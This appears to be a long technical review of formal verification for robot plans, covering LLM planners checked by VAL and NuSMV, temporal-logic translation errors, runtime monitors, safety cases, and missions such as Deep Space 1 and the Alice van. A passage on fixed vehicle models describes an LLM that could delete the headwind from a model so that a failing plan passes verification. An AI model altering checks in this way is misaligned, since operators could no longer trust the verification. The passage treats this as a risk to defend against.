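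The language models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The team therefore tried giving feedback during the reasoning as well as after it. Whenever a model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", their software paused it, had it state its current plan, and sent that to VAL. If the plan was valid, the software stopped there. If it broke a rule, the model received the error and continued. These are the shares of problems solved, by model size in billions of parameters:

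| Method | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Up to three attempts, with feedback after each | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Feedback during the reasoning | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both kinds of feedback | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Without feedback, the models changed fewer than 37 per cent of their unsafe plans by the next pause. They also gave up good plans. In one set of lift-scheduling problems, 84 per cent of the largest model's failures came after it had produced a valid plan. Stopping at the first valid plan prevents these failures, but a model cannot do so reliably without an outside check.

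The largest model took about two minutes per problem on a powerful graphics processor, with or without feedback. With feedback during the reasoning, one problem in twenty took about six minutes or more. That delay is acceptable for a courier that plans before it leaves, but too long for a vehicle that has to replan in traffic.

Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 500 problems, so an engineer who has a complete formal model should use a classical planner. Xu and colleagues see a role for language models where a validator is available but a suitable planner is not. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, both kinds of feedback together raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20 to 69 per cent.

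The 500 problems have no battery or speed limits. A plan is usually "unsafe" because it includes an action whose conditions do not hold, such as moving a block that has another on top. The results show that feedback helps a language model produce plans that follow a formal model, but not how well it plans when the wind changes how fast the battery drains.

### Language models that translate plans

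When there is no formal model, a language model can write one. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, using plans from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems described in English. They simplified the task to deciding whether a plan is valid. The language model turned each plan and its surroundings into a state machine, with a variable for the current stage of the plan, and turned the goal into the formula F(*goal*). The symbolic model checker NuSMV then tested the formula using bounded model checking.

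For comparison, the team also asked the same language models directly whether each plan was valid:

| Language model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
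| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that are valid, recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepts, and F1 combines the two. "No verdict" means NuSMV could not read the translation, and the other columns exclude these cases. If they are counted as errors, GPT-5 with NuSMV classified about 89 per cent of the plans correctly, and GPT-4o about 34 per cent.

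For both language models, the direct answer was more accurate than the formal check. NuSMV applies fixed rules, so most of the errors probably come from the translations. With GPT-4o's translations, 41 per cent of the plans that passed were invalid. A direct answer from GPT-5 comes without a proof, but a proof about the wrong state machine is little evidence that the plan is valid. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's state machines passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

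The formula may also be too weak. In the team's translation scheme, an action changes the state only if its conditions hold. If they do not, the state machine may skip the action and go on to the next stage. Suppose a plan tells the courier to charge in cell 1, which has no charging point, and then to drive on to cell 4. A state machine that skips the charging would satisfy F(*pos* = 4), even though the robot cannot carry out the plan as written. A separate property requiring that every action's conditions hold when its turn comes would catch this.

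### Well-formed translations with the wrong meaning

A syntax error in a translation does little harm because the checker rejects the formula, but the checker still returns a verdict on a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Suppose a language model translates "keep at least one unit in reserve" as F(*charge* ≥ 1) instead of G(*charge* ≥ 1). The formula is syntactically valid in Promela or NuSMV once its symbols are adapted, and every plan for the courier passes because the robot starts with ten units.

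In *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 34 papers and found that language models generally handle the syntax of formal languages well but struggle with meaning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, the standard planning language. GPT-4o produced well-formed problems 96.1 per cent of the time but correct ones only 24.8 per cent. The best model with special training reached 34.2 per cent.

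GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5's much better results with NuSMV suggest that newer models would also do better on Planetarium. But even a low error rate makes at least one mistake likely when there are many requirements. Farrell and colleagues wrote 28 for their rover. If a language model translates each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 28 are right is 0.95²⁸, or about 24 per cent.

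People make the same kind of mistake. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, checked plans for a driving robot against rules such as

G(*pedestrian* → F(*action* = *stop*)),

which they read as "always stop after a pedestrian is observed". But F means "eventually", so a robot that drives into the pedestrian and stops at the next junction satisfies the rule. To require an immediate stop, the formula needs the operator X, which means "in the next state", in place of F.

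### Using the share of failed rules as feedback

Yang and colleagues used their check results to improve the language model's prompt, not just a single plan. GPT-4o wrote each plan as a state machine for NuSMV, and users provided 15 rules. The feedback was the share of rules that the plan broke, so three broken rules gave 3/15 = 0.2. A language model then rewrote the prompt to lower this share. The team did this ten times, with 20 plans each time.

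On new tasks, plans made with the improved prompt satisfied 86 per cent of the rules on average. A prompt with handwritten examples reached 80 per cent, and the two together reached 95 per cent. Adjusting the language model's parameters gave 98 per cent, but this required more data and did not carry over as well to other robots. The adjusted model fell from 90 per cent on an outdoor robot to 63 per cent on an indoor robot and 75 per cent on a robot arm, while the improved prompt stayed at 85 per cent or more. All these figures come from checking plans rather than counting accidents.

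It is unclear how many rules the main result of 86 per cent covers. The paper gives the number as 15, but in a separate comparison the result was 86 per cent for three rules and 71 per cent for ten.

The share of failed rules is useful for improving a prompt, but not for deciding whether a robot should set off. For the courier, plan A breaks two of three rules. Plans B and C each break one, so they score the same, although one runs the battery down and the other is only late. A robot that never leaves cell 0 also gets that score. A robot should set off only if its plan passes every safety rule.

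The team's rules refer to pedestrians, cars, traffic lights, stop signs and the robot's four actions. None of these describes speed or charge, so the rules cannot limit either. Dantas and colleagues also mention a study that used formal checks to test how a language model had divided tasks among several robots, but the checks covered only collisions and task order. For energy and speed limits, the evidence still comes mainly from models that people wrote.

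### When one language model writes everything

The systems described so far differ in who wrote the plan, the model and the properties:

| System | Plan | Model | Properties | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bride and colleagues | PAT or another planner | People | People | PAT, explicit search |
| Chandler and colleagues | The checker | People, with distances from a scan | People | Their own, explicit search |
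| Xu and colleagues | Language model | Supplied with the problem | Supplied with the problem | VAL, replays one plan |
| Yang and colleagues | Language model | Language model | People | NuSMV, symbolic |
| Ramani and colleagues | Supplied with the problem | Language model | Language model | NuSMV, symbolic |

The risk is greatest if one language model writes the plan, the robot model and the formula, because it can make the same mistake in each. Suppose it reads the courier's speed limit as applying only to cells where a step ends. It then proposes the earlier plan, which charges in cell 2 and covers the last two cells in one step. It writes a robot model that records the position only after each step, and a formula that limits the speed in states with position 2 or 3. The plan passes every check because it agrees with the model and the formula, but the real robot exceeds the limit in cell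 3.

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note a similar problem with robot programs written by language models. The model that writes such a program often writes its tests too.

The most effective remedy is probably a fixed model of the vehicle, which people write and test once. The language model then only has to list actions, and the system can reject any that are not in the fixed model. Xu and colleagues set up their experiment this way, and every plan that VAL accepted was valid for the supplied problem, regardless of how the language model had produced it. In the courier's case, a fixed model with the extra variable for fast steps would reject the plan above. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the supplied problem. In the team's demonstration with a robot arm, another AI model worked out the blocks' starting positions from a photograph, and VAL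 could not have detected an error in those positions.

The vehicle model must also stay fixed while the loop runs. Newcomb and Ochoa describe PAT-Agent, in which a language model writes a model for PAT and then edits it in response to counterexamples until the user's requirements hold. Editing the model makes sense when it describes an unbuilt design. But if it describes an existing vehicle, the easiest way to remove a counterexample may be to make the model inaccurate. For example, a language model could delete the headwind so that plan B passes.

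People should also approve the properties, which are much shorter than the model. A few lines cover all of the courier's requirements. In a 12-user study that Dantas and colleagues cite, model checking improved both the quality of people's plans and their satisfaction. The study was small, however, and approval does not guarantee that a property is right, as the pedestrian rule shows. In an analysis of failed robot trials that Li and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the failures involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted by the test.

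Showing an example run to the person who approves the formulas is safer than having a language model explain them. Newcomb and Ochoa describe experiments by Moreira and Campos in which a considerable number of explanations of counterexamples were wrong. For G(*charge* ≥ 1), the system could show a run in which the battery drops to zero on the way, and the person could say whether the robot may do this.

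In independent translation, a second language model or a person translates the same requirement without seeing the first translation. A checker can then search for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. For example, plan B in a steady headwind satisfies F(*charge* ≥ 1) but violates G(*charge* ≥ 1), which reveals the translation error. The check misses the error if both translators misread the requirement in the same way.

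A second model can also translate a plan less accurately than the model that produced it. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of extracting a plan from unfinished reasoning, using 128 hand-annotated examples. The model that had done the reasoning agreed with the annotations in 87.5 per cent of cases. GPT-4o agreed in only 62.5 per cent, often because it added actions to complete the plan. This would be dangerous in a safety check, because the checker might approve a repaired plan while the vehicle carries out the original.

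Jha and colleagues, whose work Newcomb and Ochoa also review, had a language model write a program, a formal model of it and a table that maps the parts of one to the parts of the other. A person can inspect the table and notice, for example, that nothing in the model corresponds to the wind. An engineer can also easily test a new translation by running it on plans with known results. The translation with F(*charge* ≥ 1) would pass plans A and B, which are known to break the reserve, so the engineer would see at once that something was wrong.

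### Longer plans

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems that verify language models' plans handle between 5 and 30 actions. They consider tasks with hundreds of actions, such as repairing a large program, too large to check exhaustively. They also rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain, often because it rests on one or two studies.

A long plan can still be quick to check. By the formula for plans like plan B, a fixed plan of 300 steps has 301 × 302 / 2 = 45,451 reachable states, which a fast checker can explore in under a second. The number is this low because the courier's state stays small and different wind patterns lead to the same charge. A program that edits files has a much larger state, and different edits seldom leave it in the same state. The number of states can also grow quickly if the checker has to consider every plan the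 language model might choose, rather than one it has already written.

Many language models also choose their next actions only after seeing the results of earlier ones, so there is no complete plan to check in advance. The system can check a few actions at a time, but it may detect a problem too late to avoid it. The courier's first two steps at speed 1 pass in every wind, with at least four units left. Once the robot is in cell 2, however, there may be no continuation that meets all three requirements. Checking the complete plan would have shown this before the robot left cell 0.

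## Which failures the checks catch and which they miss

A checker reports a failure only if the failure can happen in the model and breaks a stated property. Whether it meets both conditions depends largely on where it comes from:

| Source of the failure | Example for the courier | Does a complete check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | The robot drives off without the parcel | Yes |
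| Sums of charge or time | The battery runs low only after a headwind in every step | Yes |
| Timing between programs | The driving program misses the signal that charging has finished | Yes, if the model contains both programs |
| Conflicting requirements | No plan meets the speed limit, reserve and deadline in every wind | Yes |
| Constants | A headwind costs two extra units, not one | No |
| Events outside the model | A parked van blocks the path | No |
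| Sensors | The gauge shows more charge than the battery holds | No, unless the model includes the error |
| Control below the plan | The robot cannot turn as sharply as the plan requires | No, unless the model includes steering |
| The property | The formula has no deadline, but the recipient does | No |
| The code | The robot runs a different program from the one in the model | No |

Every "yes" assumes a complete search, since an unfinished one may miss any of these failures.

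### Failures that a complete search finds

The check found that NASA's drilling rover could transmit before it had drilled anything. A careful tester might also have found that fault, because it does not depend on a coincidence. Checks have a bigger advantage over tests when a failure requires several things to go wrong together. In the corridor of 20 sections, for example, only one run in about a million emptied the battery.

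Races are harder still to find by testing. In a race, the outcome depends on which of two programs acts first. Suppose the courier's driving program tests whether charging has finished and, if it hasn't, goes to sleep until a signal arrives. The charging program marks the charging as finished and then sends the signal. These four operations can occur in six orders, and one of them is fatal:

1. The driving program finds that charging has not finished.
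2. The charging program marks it as finished.
3. The charging program sends the signal, but nobody is waiting for it.
4. The driving program goes to sleep and never wakes up.

The gap between the first and last operations may be a few microseconds, so the robot could make thousands of trips before this happens. A checker tries all six orders only if the model treats the test and the sleep as separate operations. If the engineer puts them into one `atomic` block, the model no longer includes the fatal order and the check passes.

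Requirements can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when they pass a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, a driver can obey both rules only in a lane at least 1.8 + 1 + 1.8 = 4.6 metres wide. In a narrower lane, a checker will find no way past the parked car that obeys both rules. Someone can then decide in advance which rule the vehicle should break, or whether it should wait.

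### Deep Space 1

A race condition halted Deep Space 1. The probe's control software, Remote Agent, included a planner and an executive that carried out the plans. About two years before the flight, a NASA team checked the executive's core services with SPIN and found five concurrency errors. According to Pecheur, the developers considered four of them important and thought ordinary testing would have missed them.

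Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. A few hours later, its operators had to stop it because of a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait forever. Two threads of the executive had run their steps in an order that had never occurred in testing. The operators restarted the software two days later, and it achieved all its objectives.

Over the following weekend, the NASA team tried to find out whether model checking could have found the fault. One group picked out suspicious sections of code, and another modelled them in Java and used a translation program to check them with SPIN. The hardest part was understanding the original Lisp code. After that, it took three hours to write a two-page model that reproduced the deadlock. The cause was identical to one of the five errors from the earlier check, but it was in another part of the executive.

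Model checking had found this kind of error before the flight, and testing had failed to find another instance of it. But model checking could find errors only in the code it covered. The weekend experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team already knew that there was a deadlock and could choose which code to model accordingly. Without that knowledge, they might have spent weeks modelling other sections. It would have taken less work to search the rest of the executive for the same pattern as soon as SPIN first found it.

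A backup computer running the same software would not have been a reliable remedy. Pecheur points out that hardware components fail independently through wear or damage, whereas copies of a program share its design errors.

### A wrong constant

With the deadline moved to step 5, plan C passes all three checks. But suppose a headwind really costs two extra units instead of the one in the model, so that a step at speed 1 uses four. In a steady headwind, the charge develops like this:

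| Step | Action | Lowest charge in the model | Real charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | drive to cell 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | drive to cell 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | charge | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | drive to cell 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | drive to cell 4 | 2 | −2 |

The last step needs four units and the robot has two, so it stops about halfway between cells 3 and 4. The plan, the search and the formula are correct, but the constant is wrong, and neither finer rounding nor a longer search would reveal that.

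### What a runtime monitor can do in time

A runtime monitor is a program that checks measurements from the vehicle against a formal condition while the vehicle is moving. It follows only the current run, so it needs little computing power but cannot warn of failures in other runs.

The obvious monitor for the courier, which raises an alarm when the charge falls below the one-unit reserve, warns too late to help. In the run above, the charge is still two units after step 4, and the battery runs out in step 5.

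A better monitor compares the measured charge with the lowest charge in the model, which the checker can record during its search. After step 1, the lowest value in the model is 7 and the real charge is 6, so the monitor detects the problem at once. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is the wind, a worn bearing or an old battery, but the robot can respond without that information. It can drive on to cell 2, arrive with two units, charge for two steps instead of one and leave with ten. It then reaches cell 4 with two units at step 6, so it avoids running out of charge but misses the deadline.

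If the alarm came in cell 3, where the robot has two units left, it would have no good response. Going on takes four units in this wind, and going back to the charging point takes at least two, which would leave none.

This monitor can still raise the alarm late if the robot has charge to spare. Suppose the first step is calm and the later ones have the stronger headwind. The charge is then 8, 4, 8, 4 and 0 after the five steps. It falls below the model's lowest value only after step 4, when the robot is in cell 3. A monitor that tests each step separately raises the alarm earlier, at the charging point, because the charge drops by four in step 2 and the model allows a drop of at most three.

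Both monitors depend on the gauge. If it is accurate only to one unit, a true drop of three can look like a drop of four or five. The engineer then has to choose between false alarms and a tolerance that delays real alarms. If the gauge reads two units too high once the robot is moving, it shows 8, 4, 8 and 4 after the first four steps of the steady headwind. The monitor that compares these readings with the model's lowest charge raises no alarm until cell 3.

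A monitor has less time to prevent overspeed than to prevent battery exhaustion. The courier needed three metres to brake from 2 m/s to 1 m/s, so a monitor has to act at least that far before the speed limit begins. A monitor for the goal needs a deadline, because no finite run can violate a requirement to reach the goal "eventually".

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear storage rooms. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a small separate program stops it whenever the laser scanner detects an obstacle within five centimetres. A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² can stop in that distance only from a speed below √(2 × 0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.22 m/s.

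The robot was required to stop immediately. The team's model checker could not express "in the next state", so they checked that the program eventually believes the robot has stopped. The program adds this belief itself after it sends the stop command, so the check would pass even if the brakes were broken. For the check, the team replaced the scanner data with randomly generated beliefs. The published excerpt of the code that generates them can produce "stopped" but not "too close". If the full code is the same, the rule never applied and the check passed vacuously.

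The physical tests are therefore the better evidence that the monitor works. The robot stopped every time the team moved an obstacle into its way. In simulation, the monitor had to intervene repeatedly, even after the team adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot out of unsafe areas. Benjumea and colleagues add that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, since it may have stopped next to a hazard. The monitor also shares its scanner and computer with the navigation software, so one hardware fault could disable both.

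### Alice, a van that stuttered

Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, describes a success and a limit of model checking on a driverless vehicle called Alice. Alice was a Ford van that the California Institute of Technology converted for the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US contest for driverless vehicles in traffic. It ran about 25 programs with 200 threads.

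One of these programs controlled the throttle, brakes and gears. It received driving commands from the software that followed the planned path, and emergency commands from the organisers, who could pause the van, let it continue or disable it. The Caltech team modelled the program's state machine in Promela and wrote seven properties it had to satisfy. For example, a disabled van must never restart, and a paused van must wait five seconds after being told to continue before moving.

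While checking an early version, the team realised that its correctness depended on two assumptions nobody had noticed. The program had to run at least once for every emergency command, and it had to use the same command throughout each cycle. But the early version read only the latest command at the start of a cycle. If the organisers sent "pause" during a cycle and "run" immediately afterwards, the program would never read the pause, and the van would keep driving. The team changed the program to store commands in a queue and process them one by one. With the assumptions in the model, SPIN verified all seven properties.

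The model could not represent lost messages, because it used one variable for both the command the organisers sent and the command the van received. The organisers also wanted the van to stop quickly, but the formula for pausing required only that the program eventually enter its paused state.

Alice failed at the qualifying event for an unrelated reason. In a test of left turns into traffic, it got stuck at a sharp corner on both attempts, repeatedly starting and braking in the middle of the junction, and almost caused a collision. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of test drives had not revealed the problem.

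Three parts of the software interacted badly. The planner produced a path with a sharp turn. To protect the steering, the controller limited how far the wheels could turn at low speed, so the van drifted off the path. Because the van was then too far from the path, a safety program slowed it, which limited the steering even more.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. In Wongpiromsarn's model, the steering angle *φ* can be at most *δv*, where *v* is the speed and *δ* is a constant. A vehicle with wheelbase *L* then turns in a circle of radius

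*r* = *L* / tan *φ* ≥ *L* / tan(*δv*).

With *L* = 3.5 metres and *δ* = 0.1 radians per m/s, values that Wongpiromsarn uses in one of the plots, the tightest circle has a radius of about 8 metres at 4 m/s and 35 metres at 1 m/s. Braking made this turn impossible by widening that circle, although slowing down usually makes a turn easier.

The state machine the team had checked contains no positions or steering angles, so no property of it could have exposed this failure. Wongpiromsarn instead analysed the van's continuous motion to show that, whenever the van is within a certain distance of its path and roughly aligned with it, the next steering command keeps it there until the following command. The equations were too complicated for the automatic method in the same thesis, so Wongpiromsarn did the proof by hand.

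The resulting conditions require a long enough straight section before a sharp turn for the van to line itself up, and a higher minimum speed during braking on paths with sharper turns. Alice's settings violated these conditions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the violation does not prove that the van had to fail, but they identify the combination of sharp turns and low-speed braking that occurred at the event. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues later blamed an unfortunate choice of parameters and concluded that the software's design was not inherently flawed.

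### A rover with enough battery

*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) adds a program to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover so that it can make decisions without people on Earth. The simulated rover patrols three places, A, B and C. It must skip a place while the radiation there is high, and it must not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

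The team did not model the battery. They state openly that they assumed it held enough charge for the whole patrol. Their results therefore cannot show whether the rover would run out of power, and that question needs separate evidence.

One verified property is that whenever the decision program sends the rover to A, the program eventually believes that the rover is at A. This property can hold even when the rover is somewhere else, for example if it estimates its position from the turning of its wheels and the wheels slip in sand. Verifying the property checks the program's reasoning, but showing that the rover arrives also requires a separate test of the position estimate.

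Cardoso and colleagues used other tools for other parts of the software. With the program verifier Dafny, they proved that the rover in their model is never at B while the radiation there is too high. They used a model checker to verify that commands to the wheels, arm and mast reach the right program and receive an answer. Runtime monitors tested whether the wind and radiation readings matched the assumptions in the Dafny model. They left combining these results to future work. Until that is done, two of the checks can both miss a fault, for example if one program treats a reply as confirmation that the rover has arrived, but the other sends it when the rover has only ended its attempt to get there.

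### The nuclear-inspection robot

Engineers increasingly use such checks as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. They break a general claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence, such as a test report or model checker output.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* presents an illustrative case for the radiation robot mentioned earlier. The robot visits four waypoints in a fixed order. A safety controller slows it if the radiation reaches a warning level and stops it for retrieval if the level becomes critical. If the battery falls below a threshold, the robot must abort its mission.

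The team made two models. The first describes the software's logic as state machines, and its properties cover waypoint order, mode changes and the abort rule. The checker FDR4 searched only 209 states to confirm that the safety controller is deterministic and cannot deadlock. The second model, for the probabilistic checker PRISM, adds the chances of encountering radiation and of entering a forbidden zone. Its 17 properties include the probability that the mission succeeds and the expected number of moves.

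In the published PRISM model, the abort rule can never take effect, so a check of the rule would be vacuous. The battery starts at 100 per cent, a move at full speed uses 20, and the rule applies only if the charge falls below 30 before the mission is complete. The charge is still 40 after three moves, and the fourth move, which takes it to 20, completes the mission. If each move used 25 per cent, the robot would have 25 left after three moves, and the rule would apply.

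The PRISM model also has a race between driving and stopping. When the robot measures critical radiation, the safety controller can switch to emergency mode, but the robot can also make its next move first, because the guard for moving does not depend on radiation. PRISM gives the two transitions equal probability in this kind of model, so the robot drives on half the time.

This race makes the mission look more likely to succeed than it should. Each of the four moves has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a forbidden zone, and each of the first three has a 2 per cent chance of leading to critical radiation. If the robot always stopped at critical radiation, the mission would succeed with a probability of 0.99⁴ × 0.98³, or about 90.4 per cent. With the race, the chance of stopping for radiation is only 1 per cent after each of those three moves, and the probability of success rises to 0.99⁷,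 or about 93.2 per cent. The engineer can remove the race by adding a condition to the guard so that the robot cannot move until the controller has reacted.

One formula also differs from its description, in which critical radiation always leads to emergency mode. The formula instead requires that, with probability 1, a mission reaches a state where radiation is critical and the robot is in emergency mode. Even a perfect controller fails this check, because most missions never encounter critical radiation. The mistake therefore causes a false alarm rather than a false pass.

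The team wrote a program that inserts PRISM's results into the safety case and updates them whenever somebody edits the properties. This keeps outdated results out of the argument, but it cannot detect a rule that never applies or a formula with the wrong meaning. The safety case also marks claims that need evidence from the robot's operation, such as assumptions about its sensors. A runtime monitor that found an assumption violated would reopen the claim, but the team left these monitors to future work.

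### The mail-delivery robot

Yan and colleagues used PRISM for their mail delivery robot, which serves eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. At each office it chooses at random between staying and moving to any neighbouring office. The safety case claims that the robot delivers the mail, and it supports this with three requirements about the battery:

- At each office, the probability of running out of power there is less than 0.5.
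- The robot makes more than eight moves on average before it runs out.
- There is at least one run in which it does not get stuck.

PRISM confirmed the requirement about the offices in eight checks. Each took around 40 seconds and covered 643,972 states and about 1.4 million transitions.

These requirements are very weak. A robot that was certain to run out of power would pass if it was equally likely to do so at each of the eight offices, because the probability at each would be only 0.125. To limit the overall risk, the engineer would have to check a single formula for running out at any office. The requirement about the average is weaker still, because a robot that starts with 20 units and uses one per move cannot run out in fewer than 20 moves. The last requirement holds even if the robot gets stuck in all runs but one.

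Yan and colleagues chose the example to show how to produce evidence automatically, and it does that well. Where earlier work had hand-written formulas for a requirement, the automatically generated formulas led to the same verdicts. The team assumed that the requirements and models were valid, and took most of them from earlier studies for that reason. The three requirements concern only the battery and getting stuck, so the safety case still needs other evidence that the robot finds the right office and hands over the mail.

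### Does a pass breed false confidence?

Both safety cases partly support the objection that formal checks make people too confident. A manager who reads "verified" next to a claim about the battery is unlikely to suspect that the abort rule never applies, or that a robot certain to run out of power could pass the check. The number of states can add to this confidence, although checking 643,972 states doesn't show that the property is strong enough. Pecheur warns that a property may hold for a system with four components and fail for one with five.

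Defenders reply that a formal model makes assumptions explicit. A test drive on a calm day also depends on an assumption about the wind, but nobody has to write it down. In the courier's model, the effect of a headwind is a number in the code, and anyone who knows the path can question it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say this use of formal models is often more valuable than the guarantees, because developers learn early which problems they have to solve.

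Alice is good evidence for the reply, since the team found two hidden assumptions and changed the program because of them. But they found these while checking an early version that did not yet work properly. Modellers have less reason to look for hidden assumptions when a model passes at the first attempt. The reply is also much stronger for constants than for missing events, because a reader can see the headwind in the courier's model, but nothing there would remind them of a parked van.

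Engineers can reduce the danger by reporting how far an assumption can be wrong before the plan fails. Suppose a headwind adds *h* units to each step. In a steady headwind, plan C reaches the charging point with 10 − 2(2 + *h*) = 6 − 2*h* units, gains four and arrives with

10 − 2*h* − 2(2 + *h*) = 6 − 4*h*.

Plan C keeps its reserve of one unit only if *h*, the extra units a headwind adds per step, is at most 1.25. Reporting this limit is more useful than reporting only that the plan passes, because an operator who measures two extra units per step on a windy day then knows not to send the robot out.
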